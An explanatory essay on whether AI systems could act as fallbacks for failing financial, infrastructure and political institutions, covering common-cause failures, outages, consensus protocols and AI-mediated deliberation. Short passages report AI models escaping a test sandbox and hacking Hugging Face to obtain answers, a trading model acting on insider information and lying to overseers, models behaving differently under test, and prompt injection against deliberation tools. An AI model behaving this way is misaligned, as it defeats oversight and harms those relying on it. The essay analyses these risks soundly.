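Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had an automated system with an equally narrow task, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The system, called MCAS, automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Like Auto-GCAS, it acted without a pilot's command, but it was designed to adjust how the aircraft handled, not to take over for a missing pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor's reading was about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS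 pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up. An Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed in March 2019 after another false reading.

The pilots on both flights were awake and trying to fly the aircraft, but MCAS could not take that into account. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know what they were fighting. The redesigned version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle gets too steep, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the controls. An automatic lending facility that relied on a single price feed would have the same weakness as the original MCAS.

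### Trust earned on ordinary days

Boeing could fix MCAS because investigators could find out which reading was wrong. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a harder problem to fix, because it comes from how people decide what to trust. In finance, wrong-way risk usually means that an exposure grows just as it becomes more dangerous. Their example is an AI system that sets margins, the collateral traders must put up, too low, which encourages traders to take bigger risks. They also use the term for a system that is least reliable when the most depends on it, which is the risk with a fallback.

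An AI system usually starts with simple, repetitive work. It does this well, so its managers give it harder tasks, and then more important ones. Danielsson and Uthemann compare this to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that a bank's promise to leave big decisions to people will last, because a competitor that takes people out of those decisions can act faster.

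When a crisis comes, the system may have years of success behind it, nearly all of it from ordinary days. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) estimates that financial institutions try to maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and care most about survival on the remaining day. A model that has learned from the 999 days has seen little of how firms behave when they are trying to survive.

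The crisis days also differ from each other. Danielsson and Uthemann trace all financial crises to the same three weaknesses: too much borrowing, a rush for cash under stress, and a system too opaque for anyone to see who is exposed. But the details change each time, and so do the reactions of governments and central banks. Policymakers like to keep their intentions vague. Senior officials come and go, laws change, and the people in charge may not know what they would do until they face the situation. No dataset therefore contains their future reactions, and Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a neural network, however sophisticated, cannot learn what is not in the data.

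### What AI can do with an unfamiliar problem

This last claim is too strong for AI in 2026. In July, two OpenAI models took a test of hacking ability with some of their safeguards switched off. As Danielsson recounts, they found a previously unknown flaw in real software and used it to escape from their isolated test environment. They then used the internet to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the attack, and the models did not have the source code. Because the flaw was unknown, it could not have been in a training dataset.

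Progress has also been fast. Breeden notes that the length of software task the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and that the pace may have increased again since. Hansen and Lee used models from 2025 or earlier in the test where so few decisions were rational when red signaled good news. A general inability to handle new situations is no longer a good reason to expect an AI fallback to fail.

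A bank run is still harder than a hacking test in one important way, because a central bank gets only one attempt at each crisis and may not learn for months whether it was a good one. A model looking for a flaw in software can see that an attempt has failed and try again thousands of times.

Danielsson and Uthemann's argument about missing data is stronger. However well a model reasons, it cannot work out what a finance minister will decide on Sunday if she has not made up her mind. Human officials cannot either, but they can contact the people making the decision. In March 2023, the Federal Reserve's board could telephone the Treasury and ask for approval. Even a more capable AI fallback would need similar access to the people in charge, or authority to act without them.

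Someone also has to decide what the fallback should aim for. Auto-GCAS only has to keep the jet from hitting the ground. A central bank in a bank run tries to protect depositors, limit losses to the public and discourage reckless banking, and these aims often conflict. When the American government guaranteed every deposit at two failed banks, it put preventing panic ahead of discouraging reckless banking. Some economists thought this was a mistake, and more data would not have settled the dispute, because it was partly about who should bear the loss. If nobody has told the fallback how to weigh these aims, it has to guess, and it may guess wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

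A system can also pursue something other than what its designers wanted, even when they thought the goal was clear. AI researchers call this misalignment. The two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. In an earlier experiment that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, researchers told a language model to obey securities law and maximise profit. The model traded illegally on private information it received, then lied to its overseers. These cases show that misalignment can happen, but they are too few to show how often it would happen in a fallback with its safeguards on.

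More capable AI still poses this risk and may increase it. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) concludes from recent incidents that the risk of misalignment will rise as agents become able to do more complex tasks with little human involvement. Testing may not reveal misalignment. Breeden points to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. This is a particular problem for a fallback, because it runs mostly in tests.

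In the Hugging Face case, misalignment made the models' ability dangerous. A stronger model might well solve a crisis that no earlier model could have, if it had the necessary information and people had agreed on what they wanted from it. Wrong-way risk is therefore still a serious objection to an AI fallback in 2026, but it now depends less on what the model can work out.

### When one event disables both

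Even a fallback that is competent and has the right goal is useless if the crisis disables it too. Suppose a payment system fails in 1 year in 100, and its fallback fails 1 time in 100 when called. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 1 year in 10,000.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables both a system and its fallback, such as a power cut at a building that houses the two of them. Suppose that a tenth of the payment system's failures are of this kind. In a century, the payment system fails once on average, and there is then a 10% chance that the fallback is already down. In the other 90% of cases, it still has its ordinary 1% chance of failing. The chance of losing both in a given year is

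0.01 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.00109

or about 1 year in 900. The fallback is just as good as before, but a double failure is now about eleven times as likely.

More generally, let *q* be the chance that the main system fails in a given year, *f* the chance that the fallback fails for reasons of its own, and *s* the share of main failures that also disable the fallback. The chance of losing both is

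*q*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*]

The table keeps *q* at 1 in 100 and shows, in rounded figures, how often both systems fail.

| Share of main failures that disable the fallback (*s*) | Fallback fails 1 time in 100 | Fallback fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year in 10,000 | 1 year in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 year in 5,000 | 1 year in 9,100 |
| 10% | 1 year in 920 | 1 year in 990 |
| 50% | 1 year in 198 | 1 year in 200 |

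If the two systems fail independently, making the fallback ten times as reliable makes a double failure ten times as rare. But if 10% of failures have a common cause, the same improvement hardly reduces double failures. Halving that share to 5% would help far more, and both systems would fail in about 1 year in 1,700. People who build a fallback should often spend money on separating it from the main system before making it more reliable.

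Wrong-way risk enters the formula through *f*. If a fallback fails 1 time in 100 in drills but 1 time in 5 in a real crisis, both systems fail in 1 year in 500, even if they share nothing. The true figure is hard to find, because you need about 300 activations in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a fallback fails less than 1 time in 100. A system needed once a century will never build up that record in real use, so its owners have to rely on drills, which may be too much like ordinary days.

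AI could make *s* larger. Bank treasuries, which manage a bank's cash, are already among the largest users of AI in banking, according to Danielsson. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and he expects most banks and authorities to end up using the same ones. The Bank of Korea is an exception, since it runs its own platform on a Korean model. If a bank's AI gets a new kind of crisis wrong and the central bank's fallback runs on the same model, the fallback will probably get it wrong too. People may also be reassured when all their systems give the same answer, although copies of one model would do so even if the answer was wrong.

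Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of the same program. Each version was very reliable, but in a million tests the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. People tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, which is another reason their mistakes may overlap.

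### Recent failures with a common cause

Shared causes of failure are often mundane. The following failures are evidence about conventional automation and shared infrastructure, because AI played no known part in causing them and no AI system stood in for the people in charge.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. On 19 July 2024, it sent out an update file that the software could not process correctly, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Windows restarted many of them, but they loaded the same file and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those that could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to start many computers in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights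 over five days.

A standby computer was no help if it ran the same security software and had received the same update. Organisations had installed that software on their most important machines to protect them. Breeden uses the incident to illustrate a dilemma firms face now that AI is finding many software flaws. They need to patch these flaws quickly, but a hurried patch can bring down the systems it is meant to protect.

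The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that operators had spent part of the half hour before the blackout calming unusual swings in the flow of power. Their measures worked but also raised the voltage. Shortly before 12:33, power plants began to disconnect, many of them because automatic protection had detected too high a voltage. The grid lost about 2,000 megawatts of generation in roughly 20 seconds. As in a bank run, leaving protected each plant but made the whole system more likely to fail, because many of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down and each disconnection pushed it higher for the rest.

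The grid had an automatic fallback designed for a shortage of generation, which makes the frequency of the current fall. The system cuts off groups of customers to restore the balance. It did so that day, as designed, but could not prevent the collapse, because cutting off customers also tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high. According to the panel, a cascade of rising voltages had never before been part of a blackout in continental Europe's grid.

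Other automatic protection did help, by disconnecting Spain from France within seconds, which kept the collapse from spreading across Europe, and by protecting generators from damage. Engineers then restarted the grid section by section, using power from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric plants that can start without an outside supply. Portugal's transmission grid was back shortly after midnight, and Spain's at about four in the morning.

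Two cloud outages followed in the autumn of 2026. At about 7 a.m. London time on 20 October, a power failure brought down part of Google Cloud's London region. Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that one can take over from another. Google restored the power, but the affected zone stayed unavailable for some time and customers elsewhere in the region could also see errors, according to InternetUA's *Збій Google Cloud у Європі порушив роботу банківських застосунків і сервісів* (2026). Google advised customers to move their work to another zone or region if they could, which helped only those who had prepared to do so. The digital bank Revolut listed card payments and cash withdrawals among the affected services. Google had restored full service by that afternoon, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*.

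The Microsoft outage of 12 November lasted longer, and automatic rerouting contributed to it. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. The defect had no visible effect until maintenance reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service moved onto the same servers, and North American use reached its daily peak. The servers should have been able to handle all of this. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) describes the Teams move as a failover, so a fallback for one service helped bring down another. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed their traffic, and more than 80% of the affected group eventually failed.

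Restarting Microsoft's servers did not fix the outage at first because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back, according to a company executive cited in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). Customers felt the effects for almost 24 hours, according to the timeline in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), and engineers restored service gradually. An AI fallback that took over a payment system could face the same problem when it handed back control if a day's delayed payments arrived at once.

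In the meantime, some trading desks confirmed trades by phone when email checks failed, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026). British police asked people to phone in urgent reports. Telephones worked because they did not depend on the failed servers, though they were slower and made more work for the staff who settle trades.

AI assistants did not have that advantage. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, also went down, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported trouble connecting to Microsoft 365 tools, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). An AI system meant to keep an office running that day might have been working perfectly and still been unable to read a message or open a file. The Bank of England cites both cloud outages as examples of trouble at one provider affecting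 many firms at once, and says that growing use of AI deepens such dependence.

### A cyberattack during a financial crisis

The multiplication that gave 1 year in 10,000 also assumes that nobody chooses when things fail. Danielsson calls it a "double coincidence" when a shock hits a financial system already under stress. On a calm day, a cyberattack on a large bank would be expensive but manageable. The same attack could have made matters much worse on 16 March 2020, when investors were scrambling for cash at the start of the pandemic, or on 1 October 2008, two weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

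Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has described how an outage can turn into a shortage of cash. If payment systems are down, firms may be unable to deliver collateral or meet margin calls. Their customers and lenders may then lose confidence and withdraw money, which leaves the firms less able to cope with the next shock.

People are also more likely to misread an outage in a crisis. During a panic, a late payment that would normally suggest a computer problem may look like proof that the bank has run out of money. The officials and bank staff who could explain the delay would already be busy with the financial emergency.

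An attack on the payment system could block the rescue, because even if a central bank decides within a second to lend, the money might not reach the banks that need it. This risk would weaken automatic lending in particular, because investors who think an attack could stop the money have less reason to stay.

An attack timed to hit during a crisis is a bigger concern than one that coincides with a crisis by chance. If the financial system is under severe stress on 10 days in every 1,000, an attack at a random time has a 1% chance of falling on one of them. But stress is easy to see in market prices and in borrowing from central banks, so an attacker willing to wait can raise that chance to nearly 100%. Danielsson thinks that governments have the patience to do this. An attacker could also create the stress by spreading a false report that a bank was failing or by disabling a smaller institution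 first.

Experience can also mislead the defenders. Each attack a bank handles on a calm day makes its staff more confident about attacks of that size, but they learn little about how the same attack would go during a run. This is a human form of wrong-way risk, and an AI fallback tested only against attacks on calm days would have the same weakness. Danielsson therefore wants authorities to plan for an attack at the worst moment rather than at an average one.

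### Fallbacks that fail separately

Engineers guard against common-cause failure by making a system and its fallback share as little as possible. In June 2026, Breeden asked whether important financial firms should have to keep completely separate fail-over systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly on empty machines. She also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions. By November, the Bank of England was saying all firms should have credible back-up and substitution arrangements for vital services.

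A separate fail-over system would need different security software, or at least updates that arrived on a different day, to protect against an event like the CrowdStrike failure. It would need a different power supply to protect against the Google outage. This is expensive, and the separation is never complete because the fail-over system needs up-to-date records from the main one. If an attacker corrupts a bank's accounts, an ordinary link between the systems may copy the damage across within seconds. The Bank therefore also mentions immutable back-ups, which nobody can alter once they are written.

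The other method is a bare-metal rebuild, in which engineers start with blank machines and reinstall everything from copies they trust. This is safer after a cyberattack, when nobody can be sure what the attacker has left in the old system. But it takes time, and customers who need to buy food cannot use their accounts until it is finished, so something else has to carry the most urgent payments in the meantime. The Bank is working with the industry to identify which payment and market activities must continue, and whether existing workarounds could sustain them all at once.

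Ukraine tried substitution in wartime after Russian attacks on the power grid caused long blackouts in late 2022. That December, the National Bank of Ukraine and commercial banks launched Power Banking, a shared network of selected branches equipped with generators, backup communications and extra cash so that customers could still get basic services in a blackout. The network began with about 1,000 branches and later grew to more than 2,000. It works because a blackout in one district does not stop a generator in another, and because banks that normally compete agreed to cover for each other.

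Power Banking also had an advantage that a British bank might lack during a cyberattack. Ukrainians could see that the lights were out, so a closed branch did not suggest that the bank was insolvent. The network protects against power cuts but would do little about a defect in software that all the banks used.

Whether a fallback is separate depends on the threat. PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, moved its systems to Amazon's cloud in 2022 to get them out of reach of missiles. Depending on a foreign cloud company made the bank safer because Amazon's data centres were far from the war, although the same kind of dependence worries regulators in London.

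A central bank could apply the same methods to an AI fallback by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers with its own power supply. The fallback would then keep working through an internet failure or an outage at an AI company. Danielsson estimates that open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, which seems acceptable for a system that has to work when the others do not. But he also points out that both kinds are trained on much the same data, so a local copy could still misjudge a crisis in the same way as the systems it was there to replace.

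## Can AI restore agreement when people distrust their institutions?

An automatic system can pull a jet out of a dive without anyone's agreement, but when people have lost trust in an institution, a fallback would have to restore some kind of agreement. Emergency cash could not save Credit Suisse because customers and investors no longer trusted the bank. A government has a similar problem when many citizens reject an election result.

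Researchers in this area often call their goal "consensus", but the word has three meanings. Computers reach consensus when they all hold the same record, and people reach it when they endorse the same statement. A group can also reach consensus by accepting a decision that many of its members dislike, as voters do when their party loses an election. Political scientists call this losers' consent. A distrusted institution mostly needs losers' consent, but most of the technology produces shared records or jointly endorsed statements.

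### Computers that may lie

Suppose several banks keep a joint ledger on separate computers, so that no single bank can falsify it. An attacker might take over one computer and make it send contradictory messages to the others. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease compared the computers to generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. If up to *f* computers may be faulty in this way, the total number of computers, *n*, must satisfy

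*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

The honest computers cannot wait for everyone, because the *f* faulty ones may never answer. The system therefore has to accept a payment once *n* − *f* computers have confirmed it. Suppose one group of *n* − *f* computers confirms that a payment went through, and another group of the same size confirms that it did not. With *n* computers in total, the two groups share at least *n* − 2*f* members. Only a faulty computer could confirm both versions, so to rule out the contradiction, the overlap must include at least one honest computer. This requires *n* − 2*f* to be greater than *f*.

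With three computers and one liar, each group has two members, and two groups may share only one computer. If that computer is the liar, it can confirm a different version to each of the others, so each version gets the two confirmations it needs. With four computers, any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. Tolerating two liars takes seven computers. Digital signatures stop a computer from misquoting the others, but they do not remove the limit when messages can arrive arbitrarily late, because a liar can still sign two contradictory messages.

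All this gives the computers a shared record, but that record may still be wrong. Four computers that read the same false share price will agree on it. The formula also assumes that no more than *f* computers fail. A common-cause failure, such as a flaw in a model they all run, can make more than *f* fail at once.

### When people overrule the code

Ethereum is a network of thousands of computers that keep a shared ledger of a digital currency, ether, and run programs stored on it. One of these programs, The DAO, was an investment fund without managers. It collected about $150 million worth of ether in the spring of 2016, and its investors were supposed to vote on how to use the money. On 17 June, an attacker began exploiting a mistake in the code. The program paid out withdrawals before updating an investor's balance, so the attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly. The attacker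 took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

The code allowed the withdrawals, and Ethereum's computers all recorded them, but many of the people who used Ethereum considered them theft. The DAO's own rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks while the community argued. On 20 July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a place where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused because they did not want a ledger that people could rewrite when they disliked the outcome. They kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic, which was still worth $2.5 billion in 2023, according to Blockworks' *Don’t Overuse Social Consensus, Vitalik Warns*.

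In this case people were the fallback for a machine. They got the money back but ended up with two ledgers. The formula for Byzantine faults cannot be used to determine which ledger is the real one, because the computers on each side agree among themselves. Users of a currency can tolerate this because they can choose either version, but having two rival presidents is a much bigger problem for a country.

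The community did not always step in. When a bug in wallet software from the company Parity locked up 513,774 ether in 2017, the community left the ledger unchanged, and the owners lost their money for good.

As a last resort, Ethereum's users can agree to adopt a different version of the ledger if something goes badly wrong. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, argued in 2023 that they should do this rarely. He feared moral hazard, with businesses starting to count on the community to rescue them. In his example, a company advertises its Ethereum-based service as the safest one available because a theft would be so large that the community would have to reverse it. Blockworks reported that Buterin wanted the community to "strongly resist all attempts to create such expectations".

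His argument also applies to AI fallbacks outside cryptocurrency. If operators expect the public to agree on how to correct a serious error, they have less reason to prevent it, and the public may not agree. The DAO's investors had several weeks and a fairly clear case of theft, and the community still split.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Language models can help people agree more directly, by drafting statements for them to endorse. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

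A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons. One language model then drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and counts them with a method that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

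The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the best original and the best revision. Each question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other.

The researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to write statements for the other five, so that they could compare the machine with human mediators. These mediators received some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest margin. The odds of a higher endorsement rating were about 36% greater for the machine's statements than for the human ones. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with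 105, but their advantage in endorsement remained after the researchers allowed for length. The machine produced statements in seconds, while the human mediators took minutes.

Participants preferred the statement revised using their criticisms over the original in 64–68% of cases. They might just have been rewarding their own extra effort, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 participants in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. The groups ranked these below the revisions that used their criticisms.

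Tessler and colleagues also measured whether opinions moved closer together, using the gap between the share of a group that agrees with a position and the share that disagrees. A group split 80–20 scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person in 25 switching from the minority to the majority. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. The score did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

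An exploratory analysis found similar movement when a group had preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may therefore come at least partly from having a mediator, human or AI, listen to each person privately and write a proposal.

A mediator designed to win high approval could do so by pleasing the majority. The researchers tested for this by converting the opinions and statements into positions on a numerical scale. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements because minority members had criticised the first ones. Participants, however, tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20–26%. Good arguments may have persuaded some minority members, and others may have given way once they saw their view acknowledged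 in the text.

The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social background. The participants discussed nine questions over three weeks in 2023. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit, which had divided the country for years, did not change. Brexit is probably the closest of the nine questions to the kind of conflict in which an institution would need AI as a fallback.

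### Critics and later trials

High approval ratings do not show why people approve. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that participants may have worked through each other's reasons, or the machine may have found wording everyone found acceptable enough. It suggests measuring whether participants come to reason about the issue in compatible ways. The difference would matter in a crisis, because people who agreed only on the wording may disagree again once somebody has to act on it.

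Other critics object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, worry that technical fixes take the politics out of political problems. Distrust can also be justified. If a government has lied about its finances, its citizens need the truth and perhaps a new government, and an AI that made them more agreeable would harm them.

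No independent team appears to have repeated the DeepMind experiment, but researchers have tested related systems. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examined prompt injection, in which a participant hides instructions to the AI inside what looks like an opinion. Such text can amplify one view, erase another or divert the statement to an irrelevant topic. Defences that included a model trained to spot these attacks greatly reduced the failures, but better detectors may also lead to more sophisticated attacks. The attacks were simulated, using ordinary language models and opinions from a 2023 British experiment.

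Groups of five are also far too small for a national dispute. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage, whereas nobody can easily check whether a single summary of 1,000 opinions is faithful or whether the model made some of them up. The proposal still needs testing, and a statement that has been through three rounds of compromise might have little substance left.

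Even then, people have to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) would reduce this burden by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That might make it possible to consult millions of people in an emergency, but they would have to accept an agreement their representatives reached without them.

In a field trial from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, including people from Gaza, used a process that combined language models with a ranking method that favours statements with support on both sides. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* that the process produced joint demands to world leaders, with at least 84% agreement on each side. This is good evidence that such tools can work even during a war. But the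 participants had already chosen to work for peace, so their agreement is weak evidence of how other Israelis and Palestinians would have responded.

### Polis and vTaiwan

Polis is an older tool that maps disagreement instead of writing a single statement. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on those from others. They cannot reply to each other, which removes much of the reward for provoking people. The software groups participants who vote alike and highlights statements that win support across groups. Polis relies on fairly simple statistics, so its record is not evidence about language models.

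The best-known test of Polis took place in Taiwan. In 2014, students occupied the parliament to protest against a trade agreement with China that they thought the government was rushing through. Volunteer programmers who had supported the protest later worked with the government to create vTaiwan, a public consultation process. In 2015, vTaiwan used Polis for a discussion of what to do about Uber, which was competing with licensed taxis. Participants first split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. As they looked for statements that could win wider support, they found points of agreement on matters such as insurance and licensing. The government drew on the results when it wrote new rules for app-based taxi services.

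vTaiwan shows that a government can use such a tool to rebuild some trust after a political crisis. It did not help during the occupation, though, which ended after politicians made concessions. Uber also suspended its service in early 2017 in a dispute over heavy fines, and returned two months later by working with licensed rental companies. The process took years and mostly dealt with issues in the digital economy, where people's political identities were not at stake. The government was also free to ignore the results, which probably made it easier to take part in the experiment but gave participants less reason to rely on it.

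### Accepting a decision that goes against you

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested losers' consent directly. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, then told every participant that the decision had gone against them. About half of the participants had first given an AI system a 45-minute interview about their lives and views. About half saw a display of other people's predicted positions, with interview excerpts from those people that they could read and hear.

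The display increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, among people who had not given an interview. It did not noticeably change people's opinions of the policies, so they trusted a decision more while still disagreeing with it, as losers' consent requires. Their willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34 standard deviations, and that result is less certain.

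Participants who had given an interview felt more heard, but the display had a much smaller effect on their trust, estimated at about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly when they lost. If that is right, the people who care most about a decision may be the hardest to reassure, and in a real crisis they would also be the most likely to resist it.

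Participants believed that a vote had settled each question, so the experiment did not test whether people accept AI as the decision-maker. An AI system that made the decisions would also need legal and political authority.

### Whom people say they trust

Surveys seem to contradict each other about whether people trust AI more than officials, partly because their questions differ. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* gives the result as two separate shares, with 58% trusting their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusting elected officials to do so. If this version is correct, between 30% and 58% of participants trusted the chatbot but not the officials.

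Only 38% of people surveyed by the Collective Intelligence Project thought AI would make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. People may trust a chatbot to explain a medical letter without wanting it to set their taxes. Trust in the companies that build AI was also much lower, at about 34% compared with 55% for chatbots in the index. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* lists about 1,000 participants per round, from all over the world, so the figures are weak evidence about any one country.

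Two American polls differ on whether people trust AI more than the government for information. In November 2025, 37% of adults said they trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, compared with 31% for information from the government, according to GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*. But in AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026*, conducted the next summer, only 9% said they would be very or extremely likely to accept something as true if an AI bot had verified it, compared with 19% for federal agencies and 49% for scientists. People who use an AI search can often look at its sources, but people who are told that an AI bot has verified something have to take the bot's word for it. In a disputed election, an AI system would have to persuade people to take its word.

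People are also wary of AI in politics. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 63% of Americans would be uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. This reluctance would skew the membership of any AI-run assembly away from sceptics. In experiments in the United States and Britain, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people reacted worse to political outreach when AI carried it out and when the outreach openly tried to persuade them.

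The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked people whether government use of AI would achieve six good outcomes, such as lower costs and fair treatment (*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, 2026). On average, 35% expected none of them, and only 37% were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas. People who trusted their government also tended to be more positive about its use of AI. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the people a government would most need to persuade in a crisis, those who distrust it, will tend to distrust its AI as well.

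### Would it work in a disputed election or a panic?

Nearly all the experiments used calm volunteers who lost nothing if their group failed to agree. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes. The Habermas Machine depends on participants writing what they really think. If a participant exaggerated to gain an advantage, the group statement would reflect it, and repeated use might teach people to exaggerate effectively.

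*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) tested whether a crisis makes people more willing to accept AI. In the summer of 2022, when Germany was short of Russian gas, the researchers asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Some read that an AI system would propose the sites, and others that a citizens' council would. In both cases, officials would approve the choice. People thought the council gave citizens slightly more say, but they judged the two processes equally fair and equally likely to work. Describing energy as a matter of national security made no detectable difference to how people compared the two processes.

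This is mildly encouraging, because the sense of crisis did not turn people against AI, but the test was weak. Participants read a text of about 250 words, and many already saw energy as a security issue, so the two versions may not have felt very different. The system also only advised a human authority, which made the final decision. If AI were standing in for a failed authority, there might be no human authority to make that decision.

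In an election dispute, one side may also be wrong about the facts. After the 2020 American presidential election, Georgia counted about five million paper ballots by hand and confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state. Courts across the country rejected dozens of challenges. Even with an accurate record available, polls found for years that most Republicans did not think Biden had won legitimately.

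A system like the Habermas Machine would be a poor judge of a dispute over who won an election. It does not check facts, and there is no sensible compromise about who received more votes. Its approval ratings would also reflect only the people who took part, and people who believe officials stole an election have little reason to join a process run by the same officials. It might be more useful months before the vote, when neither side knows which rules would favour it and both could discuss which recounts and audits they would accept if they lost.

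Even full agreement may not stop a bank run, because depositors could all endorse a statement that nobody should withdraw and each still have a reason to withdraw before the others. The AI depositors in the experiment by Fu and colleagues did better when they could make a binding commitment not to withdraw, but the Habermas Machine's statements are not binding. It also needs about 15 minutes per question, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers did not wait for a discussion before withdrawing. A mediator might help large depositors negotiate a binding agreement, but only if they started before withdrawals began.

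### When a persuasive mediator manipulates

An AI that predicts which wording people will accept can help them find common ground, but it can also help someone persuade them to accept a bad decision. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements from the Habermas Machine had pushed people's opinions in the direction of the slant. That is reassuring about the version they tested, which they had trained to win approval from the whole group, but a government or company could train another version to win approval for a particular policy.

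Conversations with AI can change opinions in ways that resemble ordinary deliberation, but they do not necessarily bring opponents closer together. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 Americans who talked to language models about political questions with participants in deliberative polls, where a sample of citizens studies an issue and discusses it in groups. Both shifted opinions in similar directions, but only the deliberative polls reduced the distance between the parties.

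In another experiment, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants worked through their views with an AI system before a group discussion. Their opinions moved by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion and 0.55 during it. Without this preparation, participants' opinions moved by 0.24 points before and 0.70 during. The AI seems to have affected when people's opinions changed more than how much. It is hard to tell whether the participants thought harder about the issue or the AI nudged them before other people could argue back, because the results fit both explanations.

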